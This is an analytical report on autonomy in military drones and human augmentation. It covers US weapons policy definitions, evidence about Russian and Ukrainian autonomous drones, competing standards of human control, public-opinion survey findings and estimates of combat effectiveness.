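# Autonomy in unmanned military systems and augmented soldiers: performance gains and oversight

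## What autonomy and augmentation mean for a fighting force

Armed forces are changing both their machines and the people who direct them. An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon platform with no person aboard, steered by a remote operator or by its own software. Autonomy is a system's ability to perform a function without human input. Human augmentation is the use of science or technology to raise a person's performance, temporarily or permanently, above normal human capability. Autonomy and augmentation can be used together, as when a drone operator takes a stimulant to stay alert all night while monitoring aircraft that navigate themselves.

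In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials want it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command needs authority from Congress, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether the annual defense bill will grant it. A growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons banned or at least regulated, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Augmentation has drawn less public argument. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation* describes brain-computer interfaces (devices that exchange signals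 between a brain and a machine) and wearable neuroprosthetics as moving from experiments towards field-ready tools, and says American work on them is split among civilian and defense institutions.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person makes the choices and the machine carries them out. The pilot of a first-person-view drone in Ukraine, for example, watches through its camera and flies it into the target. Such a strike typically takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS): a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander who decides to attack. "Unmanned" therefore means only that no one is aboard the vehicle. Remote control also depends on a radio or cable link, and most of these drones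 crash or drift away if jamming, terrain or distance cuts it.

Automation applies a fixed rule to an input that its designers foresaw. The Soviet early-warning system turned sensor readings into alarms, and one night in 1983 it reported an American missile attack that was not happening. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, overrode it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), written jointly with the German armed forces' planning office, uses the case to show the value of human judgment when a situation falls outside a machine's rules.

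An autonomous machine receives a goal and works out the steps. It plans a route, navigates without satellite signals, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike. CSIS identifies Russia's V2U attack drone as the closest fielded example, but its paper is inconsistent. CSIS first writes that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, then later that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The safer reading is that the V2U performs most of these functions alone, though how well is uncertain.

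Few machines are autonomous in every function. A single drone may hold its altitude automatically, navigate autonomously and wait for a person to pick the target. In Ukraine, software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine on drones that people otherwise fly by hand. A buyer or a lawyer learns very little from the word "autonomous" unless they know which function it describes.

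### The weapon categories of Directive 3000.09

Selecting and engaging targets is the most important function for weapons, and United States policy classifies weapons by how they perform it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued that policy as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The definitions below come from the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

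A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot, and provide terminal guidance (steering a munition over the last part of its flight). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 text had "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed the missing word, but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example would be an air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles by itself while its crew watches.

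Whether a weapon is being used autonomously depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. Someone who launches a munition at a column of tanks seen on a particular road has therefore selected the target, while someone who launches the same munition to search for any tank of a given model has used an autonomous weapon.

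Public debate mostly uses other words. A human is "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, "on the loop" if a person can watch and stop it, and "out of the loop" if a person can do neither. The two vocabularies line up roughly like this:

| Category in the directive | Who selects the target | What a person can do after activation | Nearest everyday term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; nothing, with some homing missiles | In the loop |
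| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and end the engagement | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing | Out of the loop |

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" only loosely describe how much control an operator has. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a whole flotilla once and leave the timing of each shot to software, which gives the operator less control than approving each attack would. The operator of a "fire and forget" missile is in the loop when selecting the target but can do nothing during the flight. A crew that has two seconds to stop an air-defence battery is nominally on the loop but has little chance to intervene.

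The directive has never required a human in the loop either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 version, noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy and that the directive bans no autonomous weapon. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with senior approval for most autonomous weapons. The phrase has since appeared in American targeting doctrine. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it. The stated reasons are the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries. A Pentagon official replied that a human is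 always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems the doctrine anticipates.

The directive's wording is also ambiguous. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A munition that can select targets alone, but that a force means to use only against targets an operator has chosen, seems to fit both definitions. The directive treats a weapon with both modes of operation as autonomous for approval, but if a weapon could operate autonomously and nobody plans to use it that way, its label depends on intention. A force could change that intention during a war without changing the hardware.

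Software that coordinates weapons raises a different difficulty. Ukraine's Delta system combines feeds from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors into one picture and helps to coordinate the drones that act on it. CSIS expects such software to choose targets before long, and wants the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any agent, in a munition or in a command network, that can select and engage targets. The proposal has some merit because the directive lists pointing out potential targets as a semi-autonomous function. Software could therefore do nearly all the choosing, with an operator confirming each suggestion, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous. But a definition that covers every program whose output can lead to a death would also cover many ordinary planning and intelligence tools. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t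 Need an Overhaul*, prefers an update to a redesign. The White House has already ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days of June 2026, and a review every year, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

### What counts as human augmentation

No directive deals specifically with augmentation, and the term has no agreed definition. One useful way to classify augmentations is by what they change in the person and how easily the change can be undone.

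| What changes | Comes off or wears off | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and endurance | Exoskeleton | Genetic change for endurance |
| Senses | Night-vision goggles | Gene editing for sharper sight |
| Alertness and thinking | Stimulant drug | Implant to improve memory |
| Connection to machines | Headset that reads brain signals through the skull | Electrodes inside the skull |

Most entries in the left-hand column are old. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes that armies have long used amphetamines and opioids in battle. The right-hand column lists mostly future possibilities, and in 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence and its German partner rated genetics and brain interfaces as having the most potential to transform but being among the least mature technologies. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. A surgeon can remove an implant with a second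 operation, while the soldier's children would inherit a change to the germ line.

The British-German study proposes a model of the individual called the human platform. It argues that forces constantly monitor their ships and aircraft but know remarkably little about the people who operate them. The model divides a person's performance into physical (strength, dexterity, speed, endurance), psychological (cognition, emotion, motivation) and social (communication, trust, group cohesion) parts. The study acknowledges that this is an oversimplification, but the model draws attention to trade-offs, such as gaining strength but losing speed, and to ordinary measures that work. The study recommends better sleep, food and hydration first because they are cheap and raise few ethical problems.

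The British-German study counts any use of science and technology to improve human performance as augmentation. This includes sleep and food, which a definition that starts above normal human capability would exclude. The study distinguishes *optimisation*, which brings people up to the limit of their biological potential, from *enhancement*, which takes them past that limit or adds an ability that humans lack. In the study's examples, glasses, contact lenses and, in most cases, laser eye surgery are optimisation, while binoculars, night-vision goggles and gene editing for better sight are enhancement. The distinction depends only on the result, so a permanent operation can count as optimisation and a pair of goggles as enhancement.

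The result test makes it hard to separate augmentation from ordinary equipment. By that test, binoculars are augmentation, yet armies have issued them for generations without asking whether they altered the soldiers who used them. The study acknowledges this but sets binoculars and goggles aside to focus on newer technology that is more closely integrated with the body. Closeness to the body is a second test, however, and it gives different answers because it excludes the goggles but includes the laser surgery.

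The line between augmentation and medicine is also unclear. Treatment restores what illness or injury took away, while augmentation adds something, but one device can do both. In the study's example, a brain-computer interface could offset the effects of a stroke in one person, help a novice learn a task and push a specialist beyond any natural level. Advanced prosthetic limbs and treatments for post-traumatic stress could also go from treating patients to augmenting healthy soldiers. Vaccines have long given healthy people protection they did not have, and according to the study, some novel ones may qualify as augmentation.

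The dispute depends on the choice of baseline. A stimulant may restore normal, rested alertness to the drone operator on the night watch who has been awake for thirty hours. It also keeps the operator working when any unmedicated person would be failing, which is the military reason for giving it. The drug is a repair relative to the operator's own rested state, but an augmentation relative to what people can normally do after thirty hours awake. The label matters because forces order soldiers to wear equipment, while doctors ordinarily ask for a patient's consent.

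### Why forces pursue the two together

In June 2009 the heads of the US Air Force asked what science and technology the service should pursue over the next two decades. Its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, answered in the *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010). He named two key areas in which large advances were possible within ten years: greater use of autonomous systems and augmentation of human performance.

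The first argument was financial. Manpower cost the service more than energy or equipment upkeep, yet little research aimed to reduce it, and both autonomy and augmentation could get more output from fewer people. The second was that a force whose machines plan and decide faster than people can would have an advantage over an enemy limited to human pace. The third connected autonomy with augmentation. Dahm wrote that people still did many tasks better than machines, but that natural human capacities were becoming mismatched to the volume of data and the speed of decision that technology offered or demanded. Closer coupling of people and machines would therefore become "possible and essential". The means included better interfaces, drugs or implants to improve memory, alertness, cognition, sight or hearing, and autonomous systems themselves, which Dahm counted as a way of augmenting people.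 The letter also included a proposal to screen candidates for specialist jobs by brainwave patterns or genetic markers, though this would select people rather than augment them.

The US Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2011) carried a disclaimer that its opinions were the chief scientist's own, but the service's leaders adopted them. In the foreword, Secretary Michael Donley and General Norton Schwartz wrote that a meaningful part of the Air Force Research Laboratory's effort was going into the technologies the report identified.

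In the letter, Dahm asserts the mismatch without measuring it. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft has not automatically saved the promised manpower, since Ukraine uses crews of three to six for one small drone. The consequences of putting people at risk make a stronger case for unmanned systems. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. Reducing the number of people per machine would require letting the machine make more decisions, and Dahm warned in 2010 that nobody yet knew how to test highly autonomous systems well enough to certify them.

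Eleven years later, a study by the UK Ministry of Defence and its German partner started from the human side. The study, which is not official policy in either country, describes people as central to war and also its weakest link, and it names three pressures on them. Commanders receive more data than they can absorb. Events in one domain of war now spread quickly into others, so a minor action can have strategic effects almost at once. And some weapons move too fast for people to react. A missile travelling a mile per second from 100 miles away leaves 100 seconds to respond. Drone Wars UK's *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021) called the study disturbing.

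Despite the "weakest link" label, the study argues that people should keep a role because war is a human undertaking, because societies will limit how fast machines take over, and because humans were unrivalled "for now" in general intelligence. The last reason has weakened the most since 2021. The study also argues that unmanned systems could greatly increase one person's effect in combat, but only if the interface between person and machine improves, and it proposes augmentation as the way to improve it.

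So the two programmes support each other, because more machines per soldier create a demand for soldiers who can take in more and decide faster. They are also partly alternatives, though neither document says much about this. If the operator is too slow, a force can speed up the operator with drugs and implants or hand the decision to the machine, and the more either option achieves, the weaker the case for the other.

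### What the law asks of an attacker, and how orders travel

The laws of war limit both options by setting duties for whoever plans, orders or carries out an attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting and military objectives, and to spare anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one or the harm too great. Proportionality is the hardest to reduce to a rule for a machine, because lives and military advantage have no common unit of comparison.

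Orders reach the person at the controls through a chain of command, which the White House memorandum defines as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful objective. In the United States, the president and the defense secretary give a mission to a senior commander, who turns it into plans and rules of engagement that specify when and against whom troops may use force. Each level passes a narrower share of that authority to the next, down to the crew, and reports to the level above. Superiors must still supervise the tasks they delegate, and subordinates must refuse plainly criminal orders.

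Directive 3000.09 fits weapons into this chain by requiring the people who authorise, direct or operate them to take due care and obey the law of war. With a rifle, the last person to judge the target is the shooter, who can see it, whereas with an autonomous weapon it may be the operator who activated it, perhaps hours before the strike, based on what was known then.

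## Choosing which decisions a machine may take

An operator who activates a weapon hours before it strikes leaves some of the decisions in the attack to software. To choose which ones, a force can split the mission into six functions: navigating to the right area, searching it, recognising what an object is, selecting one object to attack, engaging it, and assessing the effects of the attack.

Each function raises the same questions: what a mistake costs, how much time there is, and whether a radio link will hold long enough for a person to do the job. For a small strike drone near a front line, the answers are roughly these:

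| Function | Cost of a mistake | Time available | Need for a radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Usually one lost drone | Minutes | Low, if software can match the terrain to stored images |
| Search | A missed target | Minutes | High, if a person does the looking |
| Recognise | Mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one | Seconds | High, if a person does the looking |
| Select | The death of someone the law protects | Seconds for a moving truck, days for a fuel depot | None if a person selects before launch, high if afterwards |
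| Engage | A miss, or a hit on a bystander | Seconds | High for a pilot, just where the link is weakest |
| Assess | A needless second strike, or civilian deaths that nobody records | Minutes to days | High, because footage comes back over the link |

Errors in selecting targets mostly harm people other than the attacker, unlike navigation errors, which mostly waste the attacker's own drones. This affects how a force counts its mistakes. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter to Russia, because it can launch so many cheap drones. That holds only if each error just wastes a drone worth a few hundred dollars, and not if some of the drones hit civilian targets such as buses. The risk to civilians depends as much on where a drone flies as on its software.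 The Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine would not soon let its deep-strike drones choose targets, since they spend so long over Russian cities. The same software would endanger far fewer civilians over an empty stretch of trenches.

Whether a drone needs a link depends partly on when its target can be selected. A fuel depot does not move, so a person can select it days ahead and the drone needs no link. If a truck appears after the link has failed, the drone can attack it only if software selects it. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN give this as Russia's main reason for pursuing full autonomy, since without autonomy, satellites or a chain of relays, it can strike only targets whose coordinates it already knows.

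### Three drones compared

The crew of an ordinary first-person-view drone controls every function. The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use, automates one of them: software flies the last 500 metres to a target the pilot has selected. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test outside Kyiv in which the pilot steered the drone towards an old car on a dirt road and selected it. After a red flash confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. Russia's V2U, in the version without a modem, reportedly leaves nearly everything after launch to software.

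| Function | Remotely piloted drone | Lupynis | V2U without a modem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot | Pilot, until the last 500 metres | Software |
| Search | Crew | Crew | Software, reportedly |
| Recognise | Crew | Pilot, with help from software | Software, reportedly |
| Select | Crew | Pilot | Software, reportedly |
| Engage | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Assess | Crew, from video or a second drone | Crew, from video or a second drone | Nobody, unless another drone is watching |
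| If the link fails | The drone crashes or drifts | The attack continues if the drone has locked on | Nothing changes |

Handing engagement to the machine lets a drone complete its attack after losing contact with its operator. Jamming is often worst around the target, and the attack itself can break the link. УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes the Hornet, a mid-range drone that connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal. Steep dives swing the antenna away from the satellite, but the target lock lets the drone finish the attack.

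The two designs also differ in how long before impact a person last judges the attack. A pilot who locks on from 500 metres with a drone flying at 100 km/h has seen the target 18 seconds before impact. The V2U cruises at 60 km/h for up to an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, so the person who launched it may have made their last decision about the attack an hour before impact and may never have seen the target.

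### The evidence on the V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published the first detailed account of the V2U on 9 June 2025, after taking captured examples apart. Its central claim, quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), was that the drone can use artificial intelligence to search for and select targets by itself. HUR found parts consistent with this claim, including a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer built for robotics and image recognition. But it also found a mobile-network modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian carrier. An operator could use that connection to fly the drone manually, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

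The claim about missing communications hardware comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who works with the Ukrainian military and inspects wreckage. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* relayed his statement that at least three V2Us had been found without a modem, so Ukrainian jammers had nothing to jam. Телеграф's *Угроза будущего* (2026) dates a similar remark to September 2025. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports modems in drones from June and July 2025 but none in those from October and November. Given the September remark, the change seems to have begun shortly before October.

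The V2U's lack of communications was not permanent either. In February 2026 Beskrestnov showed a V2U with a mesh modem, a radio that relays signals from one drone to the next. Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* noted that such networks allow real-time control. The claim that the V2U has no communications is therefore true of a handful of examples from late 2025, few compared with the 30 to 50 V2Us a day that Beskrestnov had estimated Russia was launching in May 2025.

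Nobody could steer or recall the drones that lacked a modem after launch, but someone could have chosen their destination beforehand, so the missing modem does not show that they selected their own targets. The best-known evidence of selection is an attack in May 2025 on the village of Velykyi Burluk. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle, apparently recognising one another by colours painted on their wings, and then dived on vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Bondar takes this as a sign that the group chose its own targets, but V2Us still carried modems at the time, so an operator could have chosen them. Long War Journal added that the software might have confused civilian vehicles with military ones, or that its developers might have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because troops drive them too.

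A drone's observed behaviour is weak evidence of autonomy. Bondar is wary of it elsewhere, when discussing a Russian manufacturer's claim that its Lancet drone hit a Ukrainian sea drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the final manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's. TechRadar noted that no independent source had confirmed HUR's classification of the V2U.

Autonomous target selection by the V2U remains probable, but there is now documentary evidence of it in another Russian drone, the Molniya, a cheap mass-produced attack aircraft. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Operators had sent it to that station, but software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the final aim point, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental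 Russian AI-controlled drone*. The drone failed to clear a building on its approach. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that the computer's memory was unencrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing which kinds of object the drone should attack. This is much stronger evidence than an inference from a missing part, although it too comes from the Ukrainian side.

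Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Kyiv has not officially confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed autonomously in 2024, and that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and equipment in occupied Crimea. These cases are exceptions to normal practice. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own, and УНІАН reported that an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Business Insider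 much the same.

### Selecting a target and tracking one

American policy classifies a weapon as autonomous if software selects the target, and as semi-autonomous if software only tracks a target that a person has selected. This classification affects how much approval the weapon needs. Who selects the target also affects what the operator can answer for. A pilot who locked onto a particular truck has looked at it, can say why it seemed military, and can judge who was standing nearby. If software found the truck, the operator can explain only why it seemed reasonable to send a drone to that area.

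Selecting a target is also harder for the software than tracking one. Tracking means following one patch of the image for a few seconds, while selecting means telling lawful targets from everything else in view. Calibre Defence points out that this is quite achievable for howitzers and armoured vehicles, which look distinctive, but that both armies in Ukraine rely on civilian vehicles near the front. A drone could hardly identify one of these as military without seeing uniformed soldiers get in.

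Manufacturers rely on the distinction between selecting a target and striking it. The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis drone, answers worries about rogue drones by pointing out that humans select the target. But the word "autonomous" obscures this distinction. The developers of Russia's Tyuvik drone advertise autonomous strikes, but the Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that, by the developers' own description, operators determine the targets first.

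In practice the line is unclear in several cases, and the most awkward is a lost target. The standard Molniya has a simple tracker that follows a moving object by its contrast with the background, without classifying it, and keeps tracking if the link fails. Suppose the pilot locks onto a truck, the truck drives under some trees, and a tractor comes out on the other side. A tracker of this kind could follow the tractor, and the drone would then attack something no person selected. Software that can tell a truck from a tractor would make that mistake less likely, but it can also search for another truck.

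A drone that loses its lock on a target could be programmed to break off, dive at the target's last known position, or search for something similar. Only the search lets the machine select a target, and it may differ from the other two by a few lines of code. Asking whether a human selects the target won't reveal this, so a buyer also needs to ask what the drone does when it loses that target and who can change the setting.

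The larger and busier the target a person selects, the more of the real choice is left to software, since a difference of a few metres can determine who dies. Choosing an aim point on a tank is ordinary guidance, and nobody would say that the missile had selected the tank. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose a petrol station and software chose a spot within it. A lawyer could call that terminal guidance onto a selected target, but the city's air-defence commander, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, described it as machines making decisions to strike.

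Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 is an intermediate case. Ukrainian officials said that drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases, the routes and the type of aircraft, but it is less clear whether they had chosen each aircraft.

The distinction between human-controlled and autonomous weapons can also become unclear when software selects possible targets and an operator only confirms them. According to summaries by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warn that such cases carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. As suggestions arrive faster, the operator has less time to check each one. At the extreme, the operator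 just presses a button, and the weapon behaves much like an autonomous one.

### Three standards for human control

If neither a weapon's label nor the presence of an operator determines which decisions a machine may take, a force needs a standard for how much human involvement is enough. There are three competing standards.

*Meaningful human control* is the standard campaigners use. The group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in 2018. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) explains that they drew on a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an act if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. For weapons, this gives two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so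 that it would hold back where the people behind it would have reason to. *Tracing* requires that its outcomes lead back to at least one person who understood what it could do and accepts responsibility for it.

This account is attractive because it distinguishes control from approving each attack. An operator who approves every suggestion from a targeting program without checking it is in the loop but still doesn't meet the account's conditions for control. A well-understood interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles might meet them even if nobody approves each shot. The Lupynis meets them fairly well, because the pilot's reason for attacking that car is seconds old and the pilot is easy to identify. If the V2Us at Velykyi Burluk mistook shoppers for soldiers, they failed the tracking condition, whatever their designers intended.

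Critics reply that nobody can agree on what the standard requires. American officials call it subjective and ambiguous, and Liu and Xu accept that it has no universal definition and is not part of the existing laws of war. Tracking is also hard to test, since an engineer would have to list the reasons that might matter in a battle and show that the weapon responds to them. These objections are strong reasons not to write the phrase into a contract or treaty as it stands, but weaker reasons not to use it to compare two designs.

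The United States instead requires *appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force*. This standard has the advantage of varying with the task. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and open sea around it. A drone searching a town has more time and could harm far more people, so a fixed rule strict enough for the drone would be too strict for the ship. People can also exercise judgment early, when they design the weapon, write the rules of engagement or decide where to launch. The weakness is that "appropriate" means whatever the responsible officials accept. Small Wars Journal recommends a memorandum that spells out when humans may leave the loop, especially under heavy jamming, and warns that commanders in a hard war may otherwise decide for themselves.

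The "appropriate judgment" standard would not obviously prevent AI from initiating actions under human monitoring, a prospect raised in the April 2026 targeting doctrine. According to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished text, a new chapter acknowledges that American forces may have to "adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for the effects of their attacks, and expands the guidance on reducing civilian harm. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision, but this does not limit what the department may buy next.

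Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a third standard in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that "control" assumes people micromanage machines that have little autonomy, and that this will break down as each soldier directs more robots. They borrow instead from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The commander states an intent, assigns roles, sets constraints and an acceptable level of risk, and then monitors. The paper also draws on Australian doctrine, in which command involves responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is the narrower task of ensuring that subordinates carry out orders.

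This approach has the advantage of being familiar. Officers already answer for troops they cannot see or steer, and nobody thinks a colonel lacks authority over a platoon because a lieutenant chose the route. It also requires commanders to put the important decisions into the orders, including limits on area and time, which they must do anyway when launching a V2U.

But mission command depends on subordinates who can understand what an order is for, notice when it no longer makes sense, refuse it if it is criminal, and stand trial afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, answering "yes and no" to whether a machine can meet several principles of mission command. Their complaint about micromanagement fits some versions of meaningful human control better than others, since the tracking and tracing account never required constant steering. On a generous reading, "command"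 describes how a force might satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions at scale, but a looser reading would let a commander claim authority over a weapon that nobody in the unit understands.

### Whether human approval means defeat

All three standards face the objection that an enemy may ignore them. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Russia uses AI to make decisions and Ukraine refuses, Ukraine has lost, because machines decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days. He added that if Ukraine loses, there will be no arguing about the ethics of AI. Azhnyuk sells such systems, but the American doctrine also gives speed as a reason, so the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

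Whether human approval takes too long depends on the task. A person who must approve each shot will be too slow against a salvo of missiles or a large swarm. But a drone cruising towards a truck at 60 km/h flies for many minutes, and glancing at the screen takes seconds. The delays of hours or days probably come from passing intelligence and permission up and down the chain of command, and a force can shorten those without letting the drone choose.

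Jamming is a better reason to delegate target selection, though it justifies less delegation than Azhnyuk suggests. The Lupynis already copes with jamming over the last 500 metres while its pilot still selects the target. A force that insists on human selection mainly loses the ability to attack moving targets that appear beyond the reach of its link, along with some of the saving in operators. How much that loss matters depends partly on how often autonomous drones hit the right target. Russian engineers put a modem back on at least one V2U after months of flying others without any, which suggests that doing without an operator is not yet a decisive advantage.

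If each army removes human approval because the other might, neither gains a lasting lead and both lose the time in which someone could notice an error. Small Wars Journal compares the danger to a "flash crash", the sudden collapse that automated trading can cause in a stock market. Rivals therefore have a reason to want limits that bind them all, if they can find a way to check compliance, though this does not help a country whose enemy has already removed human approval.

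### What the public will accept

Elected governments also have to consider what voters will tolerate. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026, and the hypotheses were preregistered. Each respondent rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each set, the machine's role rose from advising a person, to acting with a person in the loop, to acting alone.

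Support was consistently higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force came last in all nine countries. Jungherr and colleagues found that moral objections to "killer robots" mostly did not carry over to military AI in general. People who held that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept fully autonomous killing, but this view had little bearing on their support for the other uses. The best predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI is generally beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. In Europe, distrust of Russia also went with greater support.

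These are correlations from answers about hypothetical systems, and most respondents probably knew little about real ones. Still, given this pattern, governments have considerable freedom to automate navigation, search and recognition, but much less to let a weapon kill without a person's decision. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them see it as a strategic necessity. If so, Azhnyuk's argument already has supporters among the people most worried about the technology.

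## Measuring what autonomy adds in combat

How much a force should delegate to machines depends partly on how much doing so improves results. Most of the combat evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns terminal guidance on attack drones, usually with a pilot still selecting the target. Manufacturers' figures are of little use. Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but did not explain what he was measuring. It cannot be the hit rate, because even going from 15 to 100 per cent would be only a 6.7-fold improvement.

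### Why guided drones hit more often

A remotely piloted drone is most likely to lose its link near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. Hills and buildings also disrupt the link, because the pilot may be 10 kilometres away and the signal fades as the drone descends. Pilots usually respond by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia carries it there, according to *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view drones.

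Terminal guidance gets round jamming only if the software locks on outside the jammer's reach, so recognition range matters. CSIS reports that this range has grown from about 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. At 300 metres a drone is already at the edge of the jamming when it locks on, so the longer range lets it lock on well before it gets there. The VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, also has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area until the pilot regains control on the far side.

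Guidance also takes over the hardest part of the flying. The pilot of a first-person-view drone controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, and CSIS found signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at where the truck used to be. A computer on the drone can steer without waiting for the radio signal.

Autonomy also shortens training, though probably by less than the headline figures suggest. According to CSIS, learning to use a drone with autonomous features takes between 30 minutes and a day. Jajcay reports that the standard course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks and that its graduates still need practice. But the CSIS figure seems to cover mainly the autonomous mode, and someone must still fly the drone to the target area before locking on. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had also learned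 on the job instead of taking the course.

Drones keep soldiers out of range, but most of that benefit comes from remote control. Autonomy adds to it mainly by reducing the number of launches a crew needs, which gives the enemy less time to find the crew's position.

### The CSIS estimate

In the best-known measurement, from a March 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Crews could often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

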